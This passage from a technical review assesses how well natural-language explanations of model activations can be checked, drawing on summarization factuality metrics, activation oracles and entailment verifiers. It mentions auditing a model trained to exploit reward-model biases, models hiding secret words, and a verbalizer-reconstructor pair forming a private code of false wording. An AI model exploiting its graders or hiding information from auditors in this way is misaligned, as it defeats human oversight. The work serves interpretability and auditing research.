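"Horizontal" and "east or north" each give one bit of information, but only "east or north" improves the reconstruction score. Lek and colleagues designed an alternative score, Flow-NLA, that does reward "horizontal".

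Real activations have thousands of dimensions and are unlikely to come in exact opposites, so a true detail will rarely get zero reward. But the reward depends on how well the detail separates activations that point in different directions, so a fact that matters a great deal to an auditor may get little reward because it barely changes the direction.

Results from Bazzani and Mossing fit this account. The NLAs they tested for Qwen3-8B improved on every test during the first 100 training iterations. After that, the reconstruction reward kept improving, but the explanations became worse at revealing the period in which a book was written and at mentioning a plausible technique for a mathematics problem. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that information more useful for reconstruction may have displaced these details. Other abilities, such as revealing a model's secret word, improved for most of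 the 500 iterations.

The choice of layer has a similar effect, because an NLA is rewarded only for reconstructing the activation at its own layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited a model that its developers had trained to exploit the biases of reward models, which grade answers during training. Explanations from an NLA trained on a layer just before the middle of the network mentioned reward models. Explanations from NLAs trained on a layer two thirds of the way through did not, though they often mentioned individual biases.

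### When a false detail helps

The best achievable loss depends only on which activations lead the verbalizer to write each text, not on whether the text is true. Suppose a verbalizer writes "a bakery in Leeds" whenever the target model has read a complaint about a bakery, wherever the bakery is. If it wrote "a bakery" for exactly the same activations, the best achievable loss would be the same, so the loss doesn't penalize the invented city. If the verbalizer wrote "Leeds" for complaints and "York" for praise, the invented cities would improve the score, because the reconstructor could learn what each city stood for.

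Something milder may happen with names. Lek and colleagues quote a source text that gives the performer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA explanation of an activation from this text gave his name as Kristopher Ellis, then his surname as Gellell, then his full name as Tracy Ellzell. These names are all false and contradict one another, but they correctly indicate that the passage is about someone's real name, and two of the surnames somewhat resemble "Grizzell". A reconstructor could plausibly get closer to the activation with these names than with no name. That would fit Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' finding that FVE fell substantially when they rewrote explanations to remove contradictory claims.

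Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction tests whether a text is sufficient to identify an activation, which a text can be without describing the activation. For example, a library's shelf mark identifies a book without describing its plot.

### How far the comparison with ROUGE holds

ROUGE and reconstruction scores both reward resemblance to a target, and neither separately penalizes false statements. But they treat additions differently. Every extra word that doesn't match the reference lowers ROUGE's precision, whether the word is true or false. In an NLA, an addition lowers the score only if it moves the rebuilt activation further from the original or takes up space that more useful words could have filled. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* explains that the objective scores two versions of a claim equally if they lead to the same reconstruction.

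Irrelevant text does increase reconstruction error. When *Some observations about NLA explanations* replaced paragraphs with ones from a randomly chosen explanation, the error was consistently higher than when the paragraphs were missing. Denamganaï also found that a reconstruction score can reliably distinguish explanations of different conversations. When he used a reconstructor to compare the right explanation of an activation with explanations from other conversations, the right one scored higher in all 320 comparisons. As in summarization, the errors the score misses are mostly wrong details on the right subject.

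An NLA's target is better than XSum's references in one respect, because it is the activation itself, with nothing added by a writer, whereas many XsUM references contained facts from outside the articles. But Claude's warm-start descriptions play a role similar to that of the journalists' introductions, since the verbalizer learns from them what an explanation should sound like and also learns to include guesses.

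Reconstruction is also much less sensitive to wording than ROUGE, at least in the NLAs that researchers have tested. Translating an English summary into French would destroy nearly all its overlap with an English reference, but translating the Claude NLAs' explanations into French lowered FVE only slightly, as did paraphrasing them or shuffling their paragraphs. When Denamganaï had an uninvolved model rewrite explanations without changing their meaning, the score fell by 2.1% of the distance to the score of an explanation of a different activation. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* found that the score changed little under paraphrase but collapsed when the content words were masked. On this evidence, reconstruction behaves more like BERTScore than like ROUGE.

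Unlike ROUGE, which is a fixed formula, the reconstructor is a model that trains on the verbalizer's own output, so the two can develop a private code. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* demonstrates this with small models and template-generated texts in which every fact is known. In all five runs of standard training, the pair came to rely on particular wording that was false. One such code concerned a detail that the target model had not yet read, so the wording couldn't have been describing information about that detail in the activation.

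Replacing the reconstructor with one that had never seen the pair's output exposed the codes. The share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect. Codes probably develop more easily in template texts than in ordinary English, and the paraphrase tests showed little sign of one in the Claude NLAs or in the released NLA that Denamganaï studied. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think codes would probably emerge with enough training, so a clean result for one NLA may not hold for a version trained for longer.

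## Asking questions of the explanation and of the activation

An overlap score hardly changes when one name in a summary is wrong, but a question about that name gets a completely different answer. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) and *FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) introduced metrics based on this idea, called QAGS and FEQA respectively. In both, one model writes questions about the summary and another looks for the answers in the article. If the article's answers differ from the summary's, the summary probably contains errors. Neither metric requires a human-written reference summary.

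### From a summary to a list of questions

QAGS works in four steps:

1. A program collects the names and noun phrases in the summary.
2. A language model writes questions that have these phrases as answers, and QAGS keeps the 20 most probable questions.
3. A question-answering model answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the article. It can also reply that the text contains no answer.
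4. QAGS compares the two answers by the words they share, with the same F1 calculation as ROUGE-1, and averages the results.

For a summary Y, an article X and K questions, the score is

QAGS = (1/K) Σ F1(A(q, X), A(q, Y))

where A(q, X) is the answer to question q that the model finds in X. FEQA leaves out the second reading of the summary. Each of its questions starts from a phrase in the summary, so that phrase already serves as the summary's answer.

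Take the invented summary from earlier, "The mayor of York opened a library on Monday", and an article in which the mayor is from Leeds:

| Question | Answer from the summary | Answer from the article | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which city's mayor opened a library? | York | Leeds | 0 |
| What did the mayor open on Monday? | a library | a library | 1 |
| When did the mayor open a library? | Monday | Monday | 1 |

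The average is 0.67, whereas ROUGE-1 gave this sentence 0.89. The first row also tells an editor what to correct.

Comparing answers by word overlap still causes some of the problems it caused for ROUGE. In an example from Wang and colleagues, an article names an attacker as Usman Khan and the summary calls him Faisal Khan. The two answers share a surname, so the wrong name gets half credit. In another example, the question is where archaeologists found some mummified birds. The article's answer is "six separate catacombs" and the summary's is "ancient Egypt". Both are correct, but they share no words, so the summary's answer scores zero.

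To test QAGS, Wang and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether each sentence of a summary was consistent with its article. They used 235 summaries from CNN/Daily Mail, whose reference summaries stay close to the articles, and 239 from XSum. The table gives Pearson's correlation with the workers' judgments, which is 1 for a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 for none.

| Metric | CNN/Daily Mail | XSum |
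|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.287 | 0.132 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.177 | 0.090 |
| BERTScore | 0.276 | 0.025 |
| QAGS | 0.545 | 0.175 |

On CNN/Daily Mail, QAGS had nearly twice the correlation of the best overlap score. On XSum, its lead over ROUGE-1 was so small that, with 239 summaries, it could easily be due to chance. The workers also agreed with each other less on XSum, so the labels used to evaluate every metric were noisier. Because XSum articles lack facts from their introductions, Wang and colleagues had to restore the introduction to the top of each article before the workers or QAGS could judge the summaries properly.

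Wang and colleagues checked 400 of the XSum questions by hand and found that the question-answering model had answered 32.5% of them incorrectly from the article. But using a better model did not help. On CNN/Daily Mail, the version of BERT that scored highest on a standard question-answering test gave a slightly lower correlation than the version that scored lowest.

FEQA's scores correlated with human judgments at 0.320 on CNN/Daily Mail and 0.263 on XSum. These figures aren't comparable with those for QAGS, because Durmus and colleagues judged single sentences and left out any that a system had copied from the article. None of the other metrics they tried, including an entailment model, correlated significantly with the human judgments on XSum. However, a different entailment model did best in the study by Maynez and colleagues.

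### Who supplies the questions

QAGS and FEQA generate questions from the summary, so they measure only precision. The summary "The mayor opened a library" would get a perfect score even if the article was mostly about the library's closure a week later. Measuring what a summary leaves out requires generating questions from the article and trying to answer them from the summary.

Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021), in *QuestEval*, combined the two directions. For precision, they used essentially the QAGS calculation. For completeness, which they call recall, they used

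Recall = Σ W(q) · (1 − P(no answer | q, summary)) / Σ W(q)

where the sums run over questions about the article. P is the probability, according to the question-answering model, that the summary does not answer the question. W is the estimated importance of the question. Scialom and colleagues trained a model to estimate it from which questions human-written summaries tend to answer. The final score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

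The recall formula gives credit for any answer, right or wrong. The York summary gets full credit for "Which city's mayor opened the library?" because it names a city. Scialom and colleagues accepted this because comparing the wording of answers would have rejected correct ones such as "ACL" for "Association for Computational Linguistics". They rely on the precision half to detect the wrong city.

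They tested each half separately against expert ratings of CNN/Daily Mail summaries. The experts rated consistency, meaning factual agreement with the article, and relevance, meaning how well the summary selects important content.

| Source of the questions | Correlation with consistency | Correlation with relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | 0.465 | 0.222 |
| Article | 0.305 | 0.376 |
| Both | 0.420 | 0.392 |

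Where the questions come from makes a large difference, in the expected direction. Merging the two halves gave a better overall score but was slightly worse at detecting factual errors, so keeping them separate is better for checking whether a text is false rather than whether it is good.

### Why the score blames the wrong words

Wang and colleagues hoped that the individual answers would show which words of a summary were wrong and why. *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization* (Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett, 2022) tested this with QuestEval and a newer metric, QAFactEval, on summaries in which human annotators had marked every unsupported word. On one of three datasets, both metrics were clearly better than simpler methods at deciding whether a summary contained an error. But on all three, they were worse at finding the error than a trivial rule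 that flags any noun, number or adjective that doesn't occur in the article.

The main cause is that the question generator copies the summary's errors into its questions. In the table above, the question about the date was "When did the mayor open a library?" The generator could just as well have produced "When did the mayor of York open a library?" The article mentions no mayor of York, so a good question-answering model labels the question unanswerable. The metric then marks "Monday" as false because the city is wrong, even though the date is correct.

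These errors, which Kamoi and colleagues call inherited errors, are common. In one set of XSum summaries that contained errors, 93.1% of QAFactEval's questions included a detail from outside the article, compared with 44.8% of QuestEval's questions, which are shorter. On CNN/Daily Mail, QAFactEval correctly accepted 92.8% of true phrases when the question had no inherited errors, but only 65.4% when the question contained an invented detail.

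Shorter questions inherit fewer errors but are often ambiguous. For example, one article reports heavy rain in several counties, and its summary correctly mentions Cambridgeshire. If a model is asked "Where was there heavy rain?", it may reasonably answer "Norfolk and Lincolnshire", and the metric then rejects Cambridgeshire. Kamoi and colleagues had people write 2,186 questions of different lengths for 150 summaries. These questions did not locate errors better than automatically generated ones, whatever their length. Choosing the best question for each phrase in hindsight did help, but that requires already knowing which phrases are wrong.

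Inherited errors have little effect on the score of a whole summary, because they occur only in summaries that already contain a mistake. But Lek and colleagues found that unsupported or contradicted claims take up more than half the words of the explanations from Anthropic's released NLAs, so questions written from such an explanation would probably inherit an error almost every time. If the explanation of the bakery complaint put the shop in Leeds, "How much did the Leeds bakery charge?" would have no answer in the customer's message, and the correct price of £40 would fail the check along with the city. An auditor who wants to know which claims to discard therefore needs to check them one at a time.

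### A judge that sees only the explanation

Lek and colleagues avoid inherited errors by taking their questions from the source text, as the recall half of QuestEval does. They give a judge, the language model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an explanation and a multiple-choice question about the text that produced the activation, but not the text itself. The judge's accuracy therefore measures how much a reader could learn about the text from the explanation.

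One group of 12 tasks asks about properties such as topic, sentiment, tense, language and whether a given name occurs, with 112 texts per task. Another test gives the judge ten possible continuations of a text, each 32 tokens long, and asks for the real one. These are the accuracies for the NLAs that Anthropic released:

| Target model | Properties of the text (%) | Real continuation (%) |
|---|---|---|
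| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4 | 98.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7 | 96.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7 | 98.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 | 99.0 |

Guessing would pick the real continuation 10% of the time, so the explanations clearly contain a lot of information about the text. But the judge can often choose correctly from the gist alone. An explanation that correctly describes a complaint about a bakery but invents every name and price would still let the judge rule out continuations about tax law or football. Because the questions don't come from the explanation, an invented detail lowers the score only if it misleads the judge about one of the answers.

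Lek and colleagues control for this by comparing similar texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". They paired source texts with the closest wording and wrote a question for each pair whose answer differs between the two texts, such as "Who lent the book?" This gave 658 pairs. The explanation of the other text serves as the "hard negative". If an explanation mentions only the lending of a book, the judge has to guess, so the explanation gets no credit.

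They measure the result in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms. Suppose the explanation of the Alice text leads the judge to give "Alice" a probability of 0.9, up from 0.5 without an explanation. The gain is then ln(0.9/0.5), or 0.59 nats. The largest possible gain is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, when the judge is certain and right.

Suppose the judge has to answer the question for the Bob text but gets the Alice explanation. It gives the correct answer, "Bob", a probability of 0.1. The penalty for the wrong explanation is ln(0.5/0.1), or 1.61 nats. The gain and the penalty add up to a separation of 2.20 nats.

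The separation of 1.2 to 2.4 nats that Lek and colleagues found after training is therefore less impressive than it sounds, because most of it is penalty:

| Part of the separation | After the warm start (nats) | Later in training (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the right explanation | 0.19–0.29 | 0.31–0.49 |
| Penalty from the hard negative | 0.44–0.83 | 0.91–1.86 |

The penalty isn't independent evidence of quality, because each explanation in a pair is both the right one for its own text and the hard negative for the other, and the logarithm magnifies the effect of the second role. The gain is easier to interpret, since 0.31–0.49 nats corresponds to a typical probability (a geometric mean) of 0.68–0.82 for the correct answer, up from 0.60–0.67 after the warm start. Training added specifics to the explanations, but they are much less reliable for a reader who wants to know who lent the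 book than the 97–99% accuracy on continuations suggests.

### Questions that an explanation answers about itself

A metric can also take both the questions and the answers from the explanation, but then it measures almost nothing. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl et al., 2026) uses such a metric, from the LExT framework (Shailya et al., 2025), to score self-explanations, which are a model's stated reasons for its answers. In one of the metric's three parts, the model that wrote the explanation generates questions from it, and the score depends on whether the explanation contains the answers.

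Suppose an explanation attributes a failed loan application to the applicant's unemployment, when the model had reacted to the applicant's postcode. The generated question might be "Why did the application fail?" The explanation answers it perfectly, and would do so just as well if it named the applicant's age or any other factor. Whether the explanation is true doesn't affect the result, because the question and the answer both depend only on the explanation.

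Summarization researchers use this test only to discard bad questions. QuestEval drops a question if its question-answering model can't recover the intended answer from the text that the question came from. Passing shows that the question is usable, and the actual check begins when the model tries to answer it from a second text. LExT's version can at most detect an explanation that is too garbled or vague to support a question.

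The other two parts of LExT involve the model's behaviour. One rewrites the explanation to support a different answer and checks whether the model's prediction changes, and the other removes keywords from the input. LExT averages the three parts, so a coherent fabrication can get up to a third of the total score from the circular part alone. Dhaini and colleagues also scored the explanations with a different faithfulness metric, and the two metrics disagreed on about half of them. The circular part may explain only a little of this disagreement, because they counted just the top quarter of LExT scores as faithful, which guarantees some disagreement with any metric that counts more of the explanations as faithful.

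### Putting the question to the activation

For a state claim such as "The activation encodes that the speaker is angry", the equivalent of looking up the answer in the article would be to get the answer from the activation itself. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026) gave the name *LatentQA* to the task of answering open-ended questions about activations in natural language.

Training data is hard to get because nobody can look at an activation and write down the correct answers. Pan and colleagues solved this by putting an instruction, such as one to adopt a certain personality, in front of an ordinary prompt and having GPT write questions and answers about the instruction. They then ran the target model on the instruction and prompt together, but recorded its activations only on the prompt. They trained a copy of the target model, called the reader, to produce GPT's answers when given these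 activations in place of its own. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, notes the limitation that what a reader learns this way may not generalize.

Karvonen and colleagues tried to improve generalization with more varied training. Their Activation Oracles learned from about a million examples. Some were Pan and colleagues' questions about instructions, some were yes-or-no questions about texts ("Is this sentiment positive?"), and some asked for up to 20 tokens before or after the ones that supplied the activations. As in a verbalizer's prompt, a placeholder token marks the place of each activation v. At an early layer, the method changes the oracle's own activation h at that token to

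h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as h, so the oracle can accept activations of any size. An auditor can use one trained oracle to answer both "Is the speaker angry?" and "What is the model's goal?" without training a new probe for each question.

However, an oracle's answer is also unverified. Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles often guess wrong and will answer even when their confidence is low. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that hallucination and vagueness are still problems, and its new training recipe improved capability only marginally. If an NLA and an oracle agree that the speaker is angry, both may have guessed this from the same context.

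### The same questions without the activations

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) examines where such answers come from. Information is "privileged" in the paper's sense if someone can get it from a model's internal states but not from its inputs and outputs. A reader that conveys only what the prompt contains is of little use to an auditor who already has the prompt.

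Li and colleagues began with a benchmark from earlier research. The target model reads a text that mentions a subject, such as the United States, and an activation reader has to name a related fact, such as the currency, from the model's activations. The benchmark covers six kinds of fact, including the sport an athlete plays and the country a dish comes from. They compared two activation readers with a baseline in which the same language model gets the text and the question but no activations. One was trained with Pan and colleagues' method. The other, Patchscopes, inserts a single activation into a copy of the model that has had no further training.

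| Method | What it receives | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | One activation | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| LatentQA | The activations of every token at one layer | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Baseline | The text | 0.64 | 0.68 |

On average, the baseline equalled the better reader on Llama and beat it on Ministral. Results varied by question. On Llama, the LatentQA reader was significantly better than the baseline at naming an athlete's sport (0.84 against 0.76) and significantly worse at naming a dish's country (0.45 against 0.58). The readers never saw the text, so they must have got the subject from the activations. But because the baseline did as well or better overall, a high score on this benchmark is not evidence of privileged information.

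Li and colleagues then tested whether a reader could answer the questions by first recovering the input text. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct an input from its activations, and an ordinary Llama model answered the benchmark questions from the reconstruction alone. Its accuracy averaged 0.64 over the six kinds of fact, the same as the LatentQA reader's, although it did worse on the two questions about athletes. Reconstructions from a single activation were poorer. The best version averaged about 0.31, compared with 0.38 for Patchscopes, but Patchscopes had an easier test because it produced one answer for each layer at which Li and colleagues inserted the activation, and any correct answer counted.

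Activations therefore contain enough of the text for this shortcut, known as text inversion, to work. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) turns the shortcut into a method. Its model reconstructs the source text from the activations before it sees the question, and the answer then comes from that text. After ordinary training, a 4-billion-parameter version scored 0.411 overall, while a comparable LatentQA reader scored 0.516. A round of preference training raised a smaller version's score from 0.348 to 0.409. The method is somewhat less accurate, but an auditor can compare the reconstructed text with the real one and see what the model invented.

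### Whose knowledge the answer reflects

A reader is itself a language model, so when its output states that the currency is the dollar, that fact may come from the target model's activations or from the reader's own training. To separate the two, Li and colleagues created PersonaQA, a set of fictional people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music. They trained the target model on biographies of these people, but not the reader. The prompt contained only a person's name, so the reader could get the other facts reliably only from the activations.

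They made three versions. In the first, the facts fit the stereotypes that go with each name. The second shuffles the facts among the people, and the third invents both the names and the facts. The LatentQA reader for Llama named the right country 72% of the time in the stereotyped version and 3% in the shuffled version. In the invented version, it got no facts of any kind right.

When the target model had learned the shuffled facts, the reader's answers matched the original stereotypes better than they matched those facts. The reader had apparently answered from its own associations with the name.

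Li and colleagues also reversed the roles by training the reader, instead of the target model, on the invented facts. A faithful reader should have scored zero, because the target model's activations didn't contain those facts. The LatentQA reader scored between 0.12 and 0.45, depending on the kind of fact, and Patchscopes scored between 0.24 and 0.50. Lucky guesses account for some of this, since each kind of fact had at most ten possible values, but a guess from a memorized list still isn't based on the target model.

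For an auditor, this failure is worse than getting no answer from the oracle. If the target model has learned something false or dangerous that the reader hasn't, the reader will tend to give a description that would fit a normal model, and it will sound sensible.

Karvonen and colleagues, responding to an earlier version of this work, tested their oracles on a re-creation of the shuffled PersonaQA. Accuracy was about 5% for an untrained reader, about 14% for the open models with the full training mixture, and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. They also tried the oracle on 20 models trained to play Taboo, where it named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. These answers weren't in the prompts, so text inversion can't explain them. Broader training seems to have produced readers that get some information from the activations, though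 far too little to settle a disputed claim.

The low scores may partly reflect limitations of the target models. Karvonen and colleagues' models could state over 80% of the facts in response to open-ended questions, but they did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions of the same questions. In a related dataset, linear probes trained on the activations reached only 25%. The activations at the name may not contain some facts in a form that any reader could use. Li and colleagues also tested only models of about 8 billion parameters, and they leave open whether larger readers are more faithful.

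### Questions and controls worth using

A correct answer is evidence about an activation only if the answerer couldn't have got it elsewhere. This hardly matters for claims about the input, because the source text determines whether they are correct. Writing questions from the explanation and answering them from the text gives an overall measure of precision. Doing the reverse measures completeness, provided that the questions are about specific details and come with hard negatives.

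For state claims, the questions have to be about something the researcher knows and the prompt doesn't reveal. Every test should also include the text-only baseline, which takes almost no effort to run. If it does as well as the activation reader, the questions are too easy.

Another control is to count how often the target answer appears in explanations where it would be wrong. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* did this for a set of fine-tuned models, each with its own target word. Most words rarely appeared in explanations of the other models, but for Qwen2.5-7B, "book" appeared in 40% of the explanations of models with a different word. Explanations of the model whose target is "book" would therefore often contain the right word even if the method had detected nothing about that model.

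The form of the question also matters. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, asked four oracles for secret words in different ways. Every oracle was more accurate when it scored each word in a list of possible words than when it answered in free text, and these scores were the best guide to which answers were right. This works only if the auditor can list the possibilities. For free-text answers, the best guide was how often 20 sampled answers agreed. The oracles' stated numerical confidence gave no useful signal.

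The most convincing control keeps the text and the reader fixed and changes only the target model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) took three fine-tuned copies of the same base model, each with a different secret word, and gave them identical prompts. An NLA verbalizer trained only on the base model gave three different answers. Neither text inversion nor the verbalizer's own knowledge can explain the difference, because the text and the verbalizer were the same each time. Li and colleagues propose a similar test without planted secrets, which finds inputs to which the target model and the reader give different answers, then checks whether the reader changes its answer when it receives the target model's activations.

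## Entailment and atomic claims

A checker can test each claim directly against the source text, which avoids the errors that questions inherit. Deciding whether one text follows from another is a standard task called natural language inference (NLI), or textual entailment. An NLI model receives a premise and a hypothesis and labels the pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The premise "The bakery charged me £40 for a stale cake" entails "The cake was stale", contradicts "The cake cost £60" and is neutral towards "The bakery is in Leeds". A neutral hypothesis may be true, but the premise doesn't determine whether it is.

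NLI models were close to human accuracy on the standard datasets, but researchers' first attempts to use them on summaries failed. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) describes two of these attempts. In one, choosing summaries by their NLI score increased the number of errors. In the other, NLI models could tell consistent summaries from inconsistent ones only 52% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. Laban and colleagues blamed the length of the inputs. The models had learned from pairs of single sentences, but researchers were giving them a whole article as the premise and a whole summary as the hypothesis. In one example, a model gave a probability of 0.91 that an article entailed a three-sentence summary, although nothing in the article supported the last sentence.

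### Every sentence against every sentence

SummaC splits both texts into sentences and runs the NLI model on every possible pair. These are the entailment probabilities for the same example:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Article sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
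| Article sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Best match | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The simpler version of SummaC averages the best matches, which gives 0.67. Without the third sentence, the summary would score 0.985.

Because only the best match counts, one mistakenly high probability can give a false sentence a high score. The other version, SummaC-Conv, therefore uses the whole column. It counts how many probabilities fall into each of 50 equal ranges and learns from labeled examples how to turn these counts into a score.

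Laban and colleagues tested both versions on six sets of news summaries with human labels, including the XSum summaries from Maynez and colleagues. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on consistent and inconsistent summaries, so guessing scores 50%.

| Method | Balanced accuracy (%) | Articles per minute |
|---|---|---|
| FEQA | 58.7 | 34 |
| NLI on the whole article and summary | 61.3 | 6,200 |
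| QuestEval | 69.4 | 23 |
| SummaC, average of best matches | 72.1 | 435 |
| SummaC-Conv | 74.4 | 433 |

SummaC-Conv beat the best question-answering metric by five points and was about 19 times as fast. It was still far from reliable, especially on the XSum summaries, where it scored 66.4%.

Input length was only part of the problem. With an NLI model trained on one standard dataset, splitting both texts into sentences raised the simpler version's accuracy from 56.4% to 70.3%. With a model also trained on a second dataset, accuracy was 72.1% with or without splitting. Splitting the source also has a drawback, because a summary sentence that combines facts from two article sentences may not follow from either one alone.

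### Smaller than a sentence

A sentence is often too large a unit to call true or false. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found that a typical sentence in a biography by ChatGPT contained 4.4 pieces of information, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. FActScore therefore splits a text into atomic facts, which are short statements that each contain one piece of information. For a text y with a list of atomic facts A, and a knowledge source C, the score is

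f(y) = (number of facts in A that C supports) / |A|

"The bakery in Leeds charged £40 for a stale cake" might become four claims: the bakery is in Leeds, it charged £40, the £40 was for a cake, and the cake was stale. The customer's message supports three of them, so the score is 75%.

The formula assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because these roughly meet all three conditions. Activation explanations meet them less well. For example, the formula would give "the text is in English" as much weight as "the model is planning to refuse".

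People checked biographies of 183 subjects at a cost of about $4 each. To make this cheaper, Min and colleagues also had language models do the checking. The table compares the resulting scores for three systems:

| Checker | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
| ChatGPT with passages from Wikipedia | 47.6 | 65.1 | 72.3 |
| A LLaMA model with passages and a second test | 41.1 | 58.7 | 61.6 |
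| ChatGPT without passages | 82.1 | 90.1 | 74.8 |

Without a source to read, ChatGPT accepted most claims and ranked the most accurate system last. Language models may be similarly unreliable when asked to judge claims about an activation by plausibility alone.

The LLaMA checker came closest to the human scores for two of the systems, but ChatGPT with passages was better at judging individual claims. ChatGPT mostly erred by accepting unsupported claims, while the LLaMA checker's errors tended to cancel out. A checker can therefore estimate an error rate well and still be poor at identifying which claims are wrong.

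### Leaving out what nobody can check

FActScore treats everything in a text as a claim. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found in *VERISCORE* that this works badly outside biographies. A related method extracted "3.2 is a number", which is trivial, and "All My Sons has key themes", which is too vague to test. It also split one phrase about Longwood House into four overlapping claims: that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world. A single error in a phrase like this could count several times.

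VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state and include the details needed to identify it. It leaves out advice, opinions and fiction. It then searches Google for each claim and uses a language model to check whether the results support it. VeriScore found 2.31 verifiable claims per sentence in answers that continued passages from non-fiction books, compared with 0.03 in creative stories.

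VeriScore also penalizes answers that make few claims. If an answer contains n claims and the evidence supports S of them, precision is S/n and recall is min(S/K, 1), where K is the median number of claims in answers to that kind of prompt. The score is their harmonic mean. Suppose K is 20. An answer with ten claims, all supported, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so it scores 0.67. An answer with 25 claims, 20 of them supported, scores 0.89. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) used VeriScore with GPT-5 to evaluate long answers.

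In a study by Song and colleagues, people compared 320 claims with the search results for each. The results supported 55% of the claims and contradicted only 2.8%. Nearly all the rest were inconclusive, often because no result mentioned part of the claim. VeriScore puts contradicted and inconclusive claims in one category, so its error rate includes true statements that the search didn't confirm.

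Splitting a statement into atomic claims can also remove the causal link between them. Song and colleagues give the example that a 1968 karate championship "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation. A checker could confirm both the victory and the reputation without confirming that one strengthened the other. Similarly, splitting the explanation "the model recognizes that the reviews are fake and is therefore planning to refuse" would keep both claims but lose the "therefore", which an auditor may care about most.

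Later work found that splitting claims has mixed effects on accuracy. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) warns that aggressive splitting can strip claims of context. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting raised F1 by about 0.06 on one dataset when every part came with its own evidence. It lowered F1 by about 0.07 on another dataset, where the evidence was not matched to each part. Finding evidence is less of a problem for an activation explanation because the judge can usually read the whole source text at once.

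### What verifiers now achieve

A language model can now read a document and a claim and decide in one step whether the document supports the claim. Researchers call such a model a verifier. *MiniCheck* (2024) showed that a verifier with 770 million parameters could match GPT-4's accuracy at one four-hundredth of the cost. It also combined earlier datasets into a benchmark called LLM-AggreFact.

Some apparent mistakes by verifiers were mistakes in the benchmarks. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) collected 1,749 claims from 14 datasets, 11 of them from LLM-AggreFact, and used language models to flag 344 with suspicious labels. On inspection, 117 had the wrong label and 159 were ambiguous. In one ambiguous case, the claim used "Red Devils" where the article used "United". Football fans know that both can mean Manchester United, but that information wasn't in the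 article.

Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous claims raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims) from 76.0 to 86.0. The 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck also improved but fell from second place to fifth.

Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, tested newer verifiers on 12 of the cleaned datasets:

| Verifier | Macro-F1 | Cost of 1,200 checks |
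|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.1 | $7.30 |
| MiniCheck (7B) | 80.7 | – |
| o3 | 82.1 | $8.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.1 | $15.30 |
| FaithLens (8B) | 86.4 | $0.10 |

Splitting these claims into smaller ones before checking them changed no verifier's score by more than half a point. The verifiers could evidently handle the original claims whole, which is some evidence that the exact method of splitting doesn't matter much for accuracy.

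Strong judges now agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. In *DocScope* (2026), GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each matched human labels about 91% of the time when judging answers to questions about long documents. The annotators' own majority agreement rate was 92%.

Scores on some benchmarks are still much lower. *GauntletScore* (2026) reports that the best leaderboard score on summaries of full-length CNN articles is 76.45, and the next best is 70.1. Label errors may explain part of the gap. In the sample that Seo and colleagues cleaned, the number of CNN claims labeled unsupported fell from 47 to 21, and GPT-5.2 scored 87.9 on the cleaned version.

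These accuracy figures apply only to claims suitable for checking. Before testing any verifier, Seo and colleagues used a language model to discard statements that were unverifiable or ambiguous on their own, which removed about 42% of their examples. The figures are therefore unlikely to hold for a typical sentence from an NLA.

### A judge for activation explanations

Lek and colleagues adapted FActScore and VeriScore to NLAs. Their judge, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reads an explanation and the text that the target model had read when the researchers took the activation. It splits the explanation into atomic claims and gives each one a label:

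- Supported: the source text states or reasonably entails the claim.
- Contradicted: the source text is incompatible with it.
- Unsupported: the source text does neither.
- Not assessed: the claim predicts later text or concerns hidden computation.

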